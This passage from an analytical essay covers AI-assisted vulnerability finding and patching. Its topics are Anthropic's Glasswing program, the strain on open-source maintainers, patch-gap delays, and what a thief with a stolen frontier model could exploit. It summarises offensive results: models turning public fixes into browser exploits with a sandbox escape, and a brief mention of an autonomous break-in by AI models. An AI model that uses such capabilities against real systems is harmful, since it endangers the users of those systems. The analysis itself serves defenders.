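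Models are worse at judging severity. By May 22, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is marked urgent, volunteers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

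A model can also draft the report, but the amount of human labor available limits how many reports go out. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, while Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had passed such a review. Some of the other findings were already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many bugs it knows are real. A thief could use the stolen model to find these bugs too, and a thief inside Anthropic's network might take the list of them instead.

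Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, *Claude Security*, drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw and leaves it for a person to approve. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches and check new code before release.

Testing and release take longer when many companies still use old versions of a program. The lead developer of Curl, a data-transfer program, reported fixing 24 vulnerabilities in the newest version and then preparing three older versions, which took another 55 patches (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*).

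### What Glasswing has found and fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October 6, the program had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws in all, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). KIberblick notes that outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own code quietly. Some partners have given figures, including Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

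The table shows the open-source part. The May counts of reports and patches are those that Coopersmith copied from the dashboard when it first appeared (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after a review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without a review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
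| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of total reported | 6% | 12% |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded.

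By November, the early reports were more than five months old, so the 90 days no longer explain much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, they would cover only 39% of those reports. The true share is probably lower because some patches must have fixed flaws reported later, though Anthropic has dropped some early reports as duplicates.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in early September. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 is the number of patches Anthropic knows about. VulnCheck also notes that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first.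 But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of the company's own findings that turn out to be the same bug. The rise therefore doesn't show how often outsiders find the same bugs, though it does mean that the total number of findings was inflated. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ends its post by advertising its products, as KIberblick notes.

### The load on volunteers

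The curl project shows how much work security reports create for the people who receive them. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, September 2025), the project received three or four reports a week. A team of seven usually replied within the hour, and then several of them spent anywhere from hours to days assessing the claim. Only a small fraction of the reports described a real vulnerability.

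In one week of October 2026, about ten reports a day arrived, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is around 20 times the earlier rate. If each report takes four hours of work, ten a day would occupy five people full-time. The number of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix rose from five to 13 in eight days, or about seven a week. The previous release had fixed 24 flaws in six weeks, or four a week. That week's pace may not last, but if it did, the backlog would grow even if every patch were perfect.

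Many of the reports are also of little use. According to VulnCheck, Curl's team rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine. These figures are not comparable with the 94.2% rate of real findings, because the scanner's reports to Curl had not gone through outside review, and the reviewers count a bug as real even if the maintainers see no reason to fix it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI models making Curl misbehave by combining its options in ways that no real application is likely to use, so fixing these bugs protects few users, if any.

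Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers who agree to do it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. The new service sends maintainers reports straight from the model. *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Few volunteer projects may be able to do that, since some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

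Some maintainers have changed their rules to cope. Since October 26, Curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Over 90% of its reports in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. A thief could read about them before a fix existed, and a state may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

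Other projects have paused work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software, paused all its security operations from September 17 to October 6, except to watch for emergencies, and none came. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and that the foundation wanted to show them that taking a break is fine. The foundation still published 34 vulnerability records in September, more than in any earlier month. Mbed TLS, a library for encrypting connections, may face a longer gap, because its maintainers will stop working on it in April 2027. If nobody replaces them, f for new bugs in that library will fall to zero, however good the defenders' model is.

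### How much of the repair AI can do

Programs could already write many patches by themselves in 2025. That August, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. Together the finalists found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 without human help. Two months later, Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one before submission.

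In 2026 the number of patches grew quickly where companies were repairing their own code. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, or about 100 a day. The open-source projects in the table released 532 patches between May and November, or about three a day. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can approve a patch to its own program at once, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 patches came from many companies and there is no count of the flaws they left open, but it suggests that writing the patch is no longer the slow part of fixing a vulnerability.

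AI-written patches can add to the volunteers' work. Stenberg reports a steep rise in proposed changes made partly with AI, some from people who don't seem to understand what their agent wrote. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals. A hurried patch may also miss part of the problem. Stenberg says that whenever Curl announces fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches them for omissions and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. Someone with a stolen model can run the same search without reporting what they find.

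The best public estimate of f for volunteer-run software is therefore the dashboard's 12%. In the program with 100 bugs, if each side makes 500 runs and the defenders fix 12% of what they find, the thief can use about 87 bugs. At 39%, the most optimistic figure for the early reports, the thief can use about 61. If the defenders fixed everything they found, the number would be 0.65. Starting from the 12% case, doubling the defenders' runs to 1,000 would lower the thief's total by less than a tenth of a bug, while doubling the share they fix to 24% would lower it by about 12.

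The 12% may be too high, because it leaves out the flaws that Anthropic found and never reported. It is also an average over serious and minor flaws. By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. A count of the bugs left to the thief therefore somewhat overstates how useful they are. For companies with paid staff, f is probably much higher, but few of them publish enough data to calculate it.

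### What the thief still has to do

The thief can skip most of the defenders' steps, such as agreeing on a severity rating. A false report wastes some compute but no volunteer's time. The thief's exploit only has to work on the target, while the defenders' patch has to work for everyone who uses the program.

An exploit is only part of an attack. To use the missing check against the hospital, the thief has to learn that the hospital runs the picture program, get a false picture onto a machine that will open it, and reach the patient records from there without setting off an alarm. Someone then has to read the stolen records. Officials also have to decide whether the records are worth a diplomatic crisis, and whether to risk a zero-day that defenders may discover once the thief uses it.

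Before AI, people did most of this work. Murphy and Stone argue that the number of trained attackers limited the number of attacks more than any shortage of weak targets did. They cite RAND's finding that skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. Mythos Preview has since turned patched Windows flaws into exploits for about $2,000 each.

The evidence on the remaining steps is thinner. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers mainly used models to speed up tasks such as gathering information, writing malicious software and composing deceptive messages, and rarely used them to attempt new kinds of attack. They also list two cases of much greater autonomy. JadePuffer, in July 2026, was the first documented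 ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. In the other case, attackers used an openly available harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

The abuse reports probably understate what a thief could automate, since they cover only customers whom a developer noticed. The two attacks and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models show that agents can carry out a whole operation, but none of them tested whether agents can stay unnoticed for months, which is what a spy agency needs most. This matters less to a ransomware gang, which has to announce itself to get paid.

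AI agents might make it harder to identify the state behind an attack. Murphy and Stone note that investigators have often traced attacks through human habits, such as the way someone designs exploits or reuses old malicious software. An agent that writes new code for every target would leave fewer such traces. But the model's code may also contain patterns, and its developer, which has the same weights, could perhaps recognize them. The state would then risk revealing the theft as well as the attack.

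The supply of operators also affects how much defenders gain from each fix. Suppose a hacking unit has enough people for 20 operations a year and uses a new exploit each time. It can run all 20 whether it holds 87 bugs or 61. If agents let the same people run 200, the number of bugs becomes the limit, and every fix prevents an attack. This is too simple for a state that wants to break into one particular ministry, because only a few of its bugs may be in software the ministry uses. Fixing those few would matter however many operators the state has.

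### Old systems and few staff

A large software company can counter the thief's agents with its own. Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organizations will do so. They cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

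According to Murphy and Stone, this neglect has been fairly rational, because attackers overlooked most such companies and customers bore much of the cost of the attacks that did occur. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack, so many will be unprepared when cheaper attacks reach them. Until they change, their few employees will have little automated help against AI-assisted attackers.

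One reply is that ordinary precautions still work. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, detailed logs and other standard controls published by US and British government bodies, because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. In the hospital, the missing check might let the thief take over a receptionist's computer. If that computer can't connect directly to the records system, and the system requires a second proof of identity, the thief needs another way in.

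According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak reassurance about a state with a stolen model, because many of those flaws already had fixes when they became public and a careful spy's attack may never be discovered.

The reply also depends on organizations having taken these precautions, and the UK figures show most lacked at least one of them. AI could fill part of the gap. At one Glasswing partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A small hospital could buy similar protection from a security company, but it would also have to change how it responds to attacks. Murphy and Stone found that trailing-edge organizations often leave urgent steps to people when they could automate them.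 If an agent detects the thief at three in the morning and only the day staff may disconnect a machine, the thief can continue the attack until they arrive.

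## The delay between a published fix and an updated machine

The formula counts a bug as closed once the defenders have fixed it, but on any particular machine the bug stays open as an n-day until someone installs the fix. A thief can learn from the volunteers' patch where the picture program's bug is, then use that bug against the hospital without having searched for it.

Defenders who find more bugs with AI therefore publish more clues about those bugs, and tests by Xiao and colleagues showed that a model like Mythos Preview can turn many of these clues into exploits.

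### The two parts of the patch gap

The first part of the patch gap lasts from the day a fix appears in public code until users can get an update containing it. The second part lasts from then until the update is installed on the machine. In the picture program's case, the phone maker's work on its own update belongs to the first part, and the hospital's testing belongs to the second.

The first part matters mainly for open-source software. Attackers can't study a fix for Windows until Microsoft ships the update, so only the second part helps them there. A hosted service has hardly any delay, because the supplier can install the fix on its own servers before it tells anyone about the flaw.

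The first part gets longer when a fix has to pass through several companies. In November 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released a fix for Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java programming platform that could let attackers without an account run their own code on several widely used business applications. Many companies build their own versions of Java from the same public code. According to The Hacker News' *Software Security*, Amazon had already fixed its version while Red Hat was still preparing updates, so Red Hat's customers had to wait for a fix that was already public.

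### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its security fixes appear in the code before users get them. To make the fixes harder to exploit, Mozilla restricts access to the report on a fixed security bug until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla also describes the fixes as ordinary improvements. But anyone can still read the changed code.

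Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested whether an open-weight model could pick out these fixes and use them in time. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox, simple tools and the information public on the day of that release, and told it to look for fixes not yet in that version. With no further help, the model had to work out which changes concerned security, choose the bugs and build an attack. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

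GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026 (156.0 to 158.0.1). The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Each version cost about $1,000 in compute to attack, so the six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on Firefox. The rest, which included preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment, is mostly a cost that an attacker would pay once, and a state could easily afford it.

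Mozilla released six versions in 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had, on average, between four and five days left before the next version. The attacks therefore worked even though Mozilla was releasing updates about once a week.

Published fixes alone were not enough to break into the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a part of the program with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one bug to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that these layers of defense stopped some of the attacks that AI models tried. GLM-5.3 got partway into the recent versions with a bug from a published fix, then reached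 the files with a second flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. According to Cornelißen, the model found the second flaw by itself in every attempt.

Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it is not known whether such attacks would still work. The six successes are also not fully independent, because several relied on the same unpublished flaw. Without it, GLM-5.3 might have failed against the newest versions.

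A thief with a stolen frontier model would probably already know of flaws like this. If the thief knows a way out of the sandbox that Mozilla hasn't found, any published fix for a bug inside the sandbox could supply the first step of an attack. N-days and bugs that only the thief knows are therefore more useful together than separately, and a browser with frequent fixes gives the thief frequent chances to combine them.

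Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer planned to publish its weights in early November. They also make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defense. Because they worked offline, they didn't test how hard it would be to bring real victims to the page or to avoid detection.

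### How quickly attackers use a shipped fix

Once an update is available, each user or organization has to install it, and attackers can start working on ways to exploit the flaw the same day. GitLab, whose software many programmers use to store and review code, fixed a critical flaw on August 17, 2026. The flaw let people change or delete public projects without an account. Researchers reproduced it within minutes using only GitLab's announcement and the changed code, according to Field Effect's *Critical GitLab vulnerability exploited days after disclosure* (2026). By August 20, other researchers had reported attempts to exploit it on honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks.

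GitLab updated the servers it runs for its customers, so those customers didn't need to do anything. Organizations that ran GitLab on their own servers had three days or less to install the fix. Field Effect, which sells security services, links the attackers' speed to the growing use of AI for studying patches, but gives no evidence that these attackers used AI. An attempt on a decoy doesn't show how many real servers were still vulnerable.

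Installing an update doesn't always fix the flaw. In October, a week after GitLab released a fix for a different critical flaw, an attacker tried to exploit it on the server of Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system. The Hacker News reports that the server was still vulnerable because of its version of Ruby, a programming language. Alpine's team found no sign that the attack had worked, but it couldn't rule this out and rebuilt the server from scratch.

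The year's largest test involved PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of websites. In August, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's models to find two critical flaws, later called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies involved kept the flaws secret for about two months so that patches would be ready when the flaws were made public.

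The secrecy failed in the last few days before the patches. On October 17, four days before their release, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked against a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Many websites went offline as a precaution until they could update. A PHP developer quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) said that only a new version would solve the problem, so administrators had few other options.

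*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass attacks began shortly after the patches for the PHP2Shell flaws came out on October 21, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network. One of the break-ins reached a network linked to the US government.

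Administrators who updated promptly in October needed to update again in November. PHP's developers had learned of a third related flaw, but they left its fix for a routine release because an attack would require "a very unlikely combination" of settings, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. On November 19 they fixed another critical flaw, phpAfterShell, which the October updates had left open. The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used it. But an organization that took four weeks to install the October fixes on all its servers would have had to start again just as it finished.

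These cases show how fast attackers can be, but they give only a rough idea of how slowly organizations install fixes. They don't show what share of servers was still vulnerable a week or a month after each fix was published, and that share determines how much a thief can gain.

### Machines that stay unpatched for years

Some machines may never get the fix. If the hospital's scanner contains the picture program, the hospital may not know, because the program is one of the scanner's many small parts. Once the volunteers release their patch, the scanner's maker has to build it into an update and check that the scanner still works safely. The hospital then has to take the scanner out of use to install the update. If the hospital keeps the scanner for 15 years and the maker stops supporting it after eight, nobody will supply updates for the last seven.

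Factory controls, security cameras and heating systems have much the same problem. Many can't update themselves, and stopping a production line to install a patch may cost more than the owner thinks the risk justifies. John Gallagher of Viakoo told Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, that such devices have "sparse patching schedules" and that their owners often don't know which devices they have. Gallagher gave no figures and has a commercial interest, since Viakoo sells tools for maintaining these devices, but his description fits how they work.

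Known bugs also accumulate in such devices. If the picture program gets five security fixes a year for bugs that were there from the start, a scanner that has gone six years without an update has 30 published bugs. An attacker doesn't need a frontier model to find any of them. The owner's best protection is to keep the device off the internet and limit which other machines can connect to it. This isn't possible for a home router, which has to connect to the internet. Cornelißen says that Ament and colleagues were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

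### Faster releases, private fixes and automatic updates

Releasing updates more often shortens the first part of the delay. Suppose an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and a fix enters the public code at a random point between two releases. With a release every four weeks, the attacker can use the exploit for about 12 days on average before the update ships. With weekly releases, the average falls to 1.8 days. Firefox and Chrome now both ship weekly, but Ament and colleagues warn that this might still be too slow and suggest also moving fixes more quickly from test versions to the main release.

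More frequent releases leave less time to check each one. A hospital that tests every browser update has 52 a year to test instead of 13, and may skip some. Using AI to write patches faster also has risks. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models seldom removed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. The six flaws were unusually complex, and newer models may do better. An incomplete patch is especially dangerous once it is public, because it shows attackers where to look while the flaw can still be exploited.

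A project can also keep a fix out of the public code until the update is ready. This removes most of the first part of the gap, but fewer people can review the fix, and volunteers who don't know about it can't help. The secret can also leak, as it did with PHP. Calif, which also found Java4Shell, said news of that flaw had leaked too. Even a vague leak can be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the public patch came out.

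Keeping a fix secret protects users less when an attacker has stolen the defenders' model, because the thief can find the same bug without a leak. In the program with 100 bugs, a thief who makes 23 runs a month has a 37% chance of finding a given bug during two months of secrecy, but only about a 5% chance in one week. It therefore makes sense to keep a fix private for a few days while developers prepare the update, but holding it for months gives the thief time to find the bug.

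Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes for several bugs at once if an attacker could combine them. Staggering the fixes keeps attackers from learning about all the bugs at once, but it leaves some unpatched for longer, which again helps a thief who has already found them.

Automatic updates shorten the second part of the gap, and they help most with users who would otherwise never update. However, a faulty update can break many machines before anyone notices, so a hospital might accept automatic updates on its office computers but not on its scanners. A maker can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small group of users first, although this leaves the others exposed for a few more days.

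Attackers can also use an update system to deliver their own software. In October 2026, users of the coding tool Cursor received a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in what looked like a legitimate update. Cursor said the malicious version affected at most 5,000 users. The following week, developers disclosed a flaw in the program that installs updates on the Debian and Ubuntu operating systems. The flaw could let an attacker who controlled a download replace it with something else. Both incidents are reasons to protect update systems better, but most users probably face a greater risk from going without updates.

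### How much of a head start is left

A slow installer loses part of the defenders' head start. Suppose again that the defenders halve the number of findable bugs every three months and publish each fix at once. If a machine is always L months behind, and the head start is H months, the share of bugs still open on that machine when the attacker gets the model is:

(1/2)^((H − L)/3)

The delay, L, shortens the head start, H, by the same amount. If L is as long as H or longer, the machine has none of the fixes when the head start ends, and every bug is still open.

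Glasswing's first partners got a head start of about five months. In September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived. The table shows how different delays affect a five-month head start and a one-year head start.

| Installation delay | Bugs open after a 5-month head start | Share of all bugs that are open and already public | Bugs open after a 12-month head start |
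|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 33% | 2% | 7% |
| One month | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| Three months | 63% | 31% | 13% |
| Five months | 100% | 69% | 20% |
| Never updated | 100% | 69% | 100% |

Browser users who update within a week keep nearly all of the benefit. The hospital, with its three-month delay, has the protection of a two-month head start. Of the program's 100 bugs, 63 are open on the hospital's machines, and the thief can learn about 31 of these by reading the published fixes.

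A machine that nobody updates may be worse off than if the defenders had never searched for bugs. Without published fixes, a thief making 23 runs a month would need three months to find 50 of the 100 bugs. With them, the thief can learn about 69 on the first day. Not all of these would lead to a working exploit, but the same is true of the bugs the thief would have found alone. Criminals can read the fixes too, and Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a free model may be enough to exploit some of the bugs they reveal. These machines are therefore in danger even if nobody steals a frontier model.

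The calculation treats every fix alike, but a sensible hospital would install the most urgent ones within days and leave the rest for later. If it can tell which fixes are urgent, its position would be better than the calculated 63%. If it can't, cutting its delay from three months to one would protect it as much as giving defenders two more months of head start.

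## Newer models against a stolen copy that does not improve

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps training new models. Defenders can therefore run the stolen version on their own code to see which flaws the thief is likely to find, and run a newer model to find more. If this works, the copy loses value with every release, even if nobody discovers the theft.

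### What a newer model takes from the thief

Running the stolen version themselves helps defenders a lot in the program with 100 bugs. After 500 runs by each side, the thief has, on average, less than one bug that the defenders haven't also found. It helps little in the program with 10,000 harder bugs, because the two sides mostly find different ones.

A newer model helps more in that program if it is much better. In the table, the thief makes 500 runs with the stolen copy, which has a 0.01% chance per run of finding any given bug. The defenders also make 500 runs and fix everything they find.

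| Defenders' chance of finding a given bug per run | Compared with the stolen copy | Thief-only bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | The same | 464 |
| 0.02% | 2 times | 441 |
| 0.05% | 5 times | 380 |
| 0.2% | 20 times | 179 |
| 1% | 100 times | 3 |

A newer model twice as good hardly helps the defenders, while one 20 times as good removes more than 60% of the thief's bugs. The defenders could get the same result from 10,000 runs of the old version, so the newer model is cheaper unless each run costs at least 20 times as much. If the thief also buys more runs, making 10,000 against the defenders' 500, the thief would hold about 2,300 bugs that the defenders had missed, even though the defenders had the better model.

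The gain also depends on repairs. If defenders fix only 12% of what they find, as in the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, a model 20 times as good lowers the number from 485 to 451.

A thief can use each bug until the defenders find and fix it, so better models mainly shorten the time a bug stays useful. The exploits in RAND's private collection had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. If defenders halve the number of findable bugs every three months, a bug lasts 4.3 months on average. An intelligence service that used to save exploits for years would have to use them quickly or keep finding replacements.

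### Finding the same bugs

The table assumes that the newer model is better at finding every bug. In practice, it may find hundreds of bugs that the stolen copy would never find, and fixing those does nothing to stop this thief. The newer model may also miss a few bugs that the stolen copy finds.

Suppose a newer model is three times as good as the stolen copy at finding 90 of the 100 bugs in the smaller program, but never finds the other ten. The thief has made 500 runs and holds nearly all 100. If the defenders have money for 200 runs and use only the newer model, the thief keeps about ten bugs. If they use only the older model, the one that was stolen, the thief keeps about 13. If they use each model for 100 runs, the thief keeps about five. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep using an old model after a better one comes out, and a developer that suspects a theft has a reason to keep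 the old model available.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in his own harness. They found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two matched bugs that Mythos had found, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Ottenheimer took this as a sign that the fear of Mythos was marketing. His test suggests that cheaper models can find some of the same bugs, but eight bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and it is unclear whether Mythos would have found the other six.

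### Mozilla's work with two models

The best public record of successive models searching the same code comes from Firefox. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

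Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems. Its engineers first asked Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, and watched it work to improve its instructions. Once this went well, they ran many copies at once, each searching one file. They also built the steps for handling bugs after they were found, such as removing duplicates and tracking each bug until its fix shipped. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap in the new model.

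Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total included 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41 of the April bugs. The remaining 111 came in roughly equal parts from further finds by Mythos Preview, finds by other models in the same harness, and older methods such as fuzzing. In total, Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 bugs and other models in the harness found about 37.

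Mozilla got this apparent eightfold improvement without giving the models equal budgets or the same unsearched code. It credits both the models and better methods for directing them. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a post in which Mozilla said it had used an early version of Mythos Preview. If this was the early version that outside testers evaluated, it was only about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and weaker than the version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners in April.

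Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises the same problem for software in general. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding bugs. It was more confident that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves defenders' time.

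### Larger gains in building exploits

The improvement in building exploits is much easier to see. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The table compares earlier and later models on several measures. The Linux results are for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine.

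| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in Anthropic's test | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 |
| CyScenarioBench, complete simulated attacks | Mythos Preview: 29.2% | Mythos 5: 36.7% |
| ExploitGym, exploits for known flaws | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
| Linux flaws turned into exploits, same harness | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |

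Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the two results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work. The Linux comparison is the most useful of the four because both models used the same harness.

Some older tests can no longer separate the best models. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a past vulnerability and has to crash the program. Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has scored about as high as the test allows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.8% in preview and 85.6% after an update, according to CyberMaterial. Small gains near the top of such a test don't show that models have stopped improving. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws in its test can lead to a full exploit, so scores on it may reach a similar limit.

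These improvements help defenders less directly than better bug-finding does, because an exploit shows how serious a flaw is but doesn't remove it. A thief wants the exploit itself, and a stolen copy that is a generation behind in building exploits would fail to exploit some of the bugs it finds. The
older model therefore limits the thief even where defenders haven't fixed the bugs.

A newer model isn't always stronger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, while Opus 4.8, a later model that anyone could buy, scored 38.1% (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). If a thief had Mythos Preview, defenders limited to Opus 4.8 would have had the weaker model even though it was newer.

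### Whether the finds are running out

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes that the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If Holley is right, each new model should find fewer bugs in old code, and a thief with an old copy should eventually find none.

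Curl seemed close to that point in the spring of 2026. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its lead developer saw no evidence that the new model found more than the older tools. Yet by October, Curl had released fixes for 24 vulnerabilities in a single version, and more were waiting. Most of Curl's flaws are minor, and many more people were searching by then. Still, a search with April's best model had left dozens of bugs for other people and tools to find.

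The evidence from Firefox is similar. Mozilla kept using frontier models to search the browser through the third quarter (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. Mythos Preview had found 180 high-severity bugs in the spring, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Cyber, which could mean that fewer undiscovered flaws remain or that OpenAI searched less of the browser. Some of the 81 may also be in code added after April.

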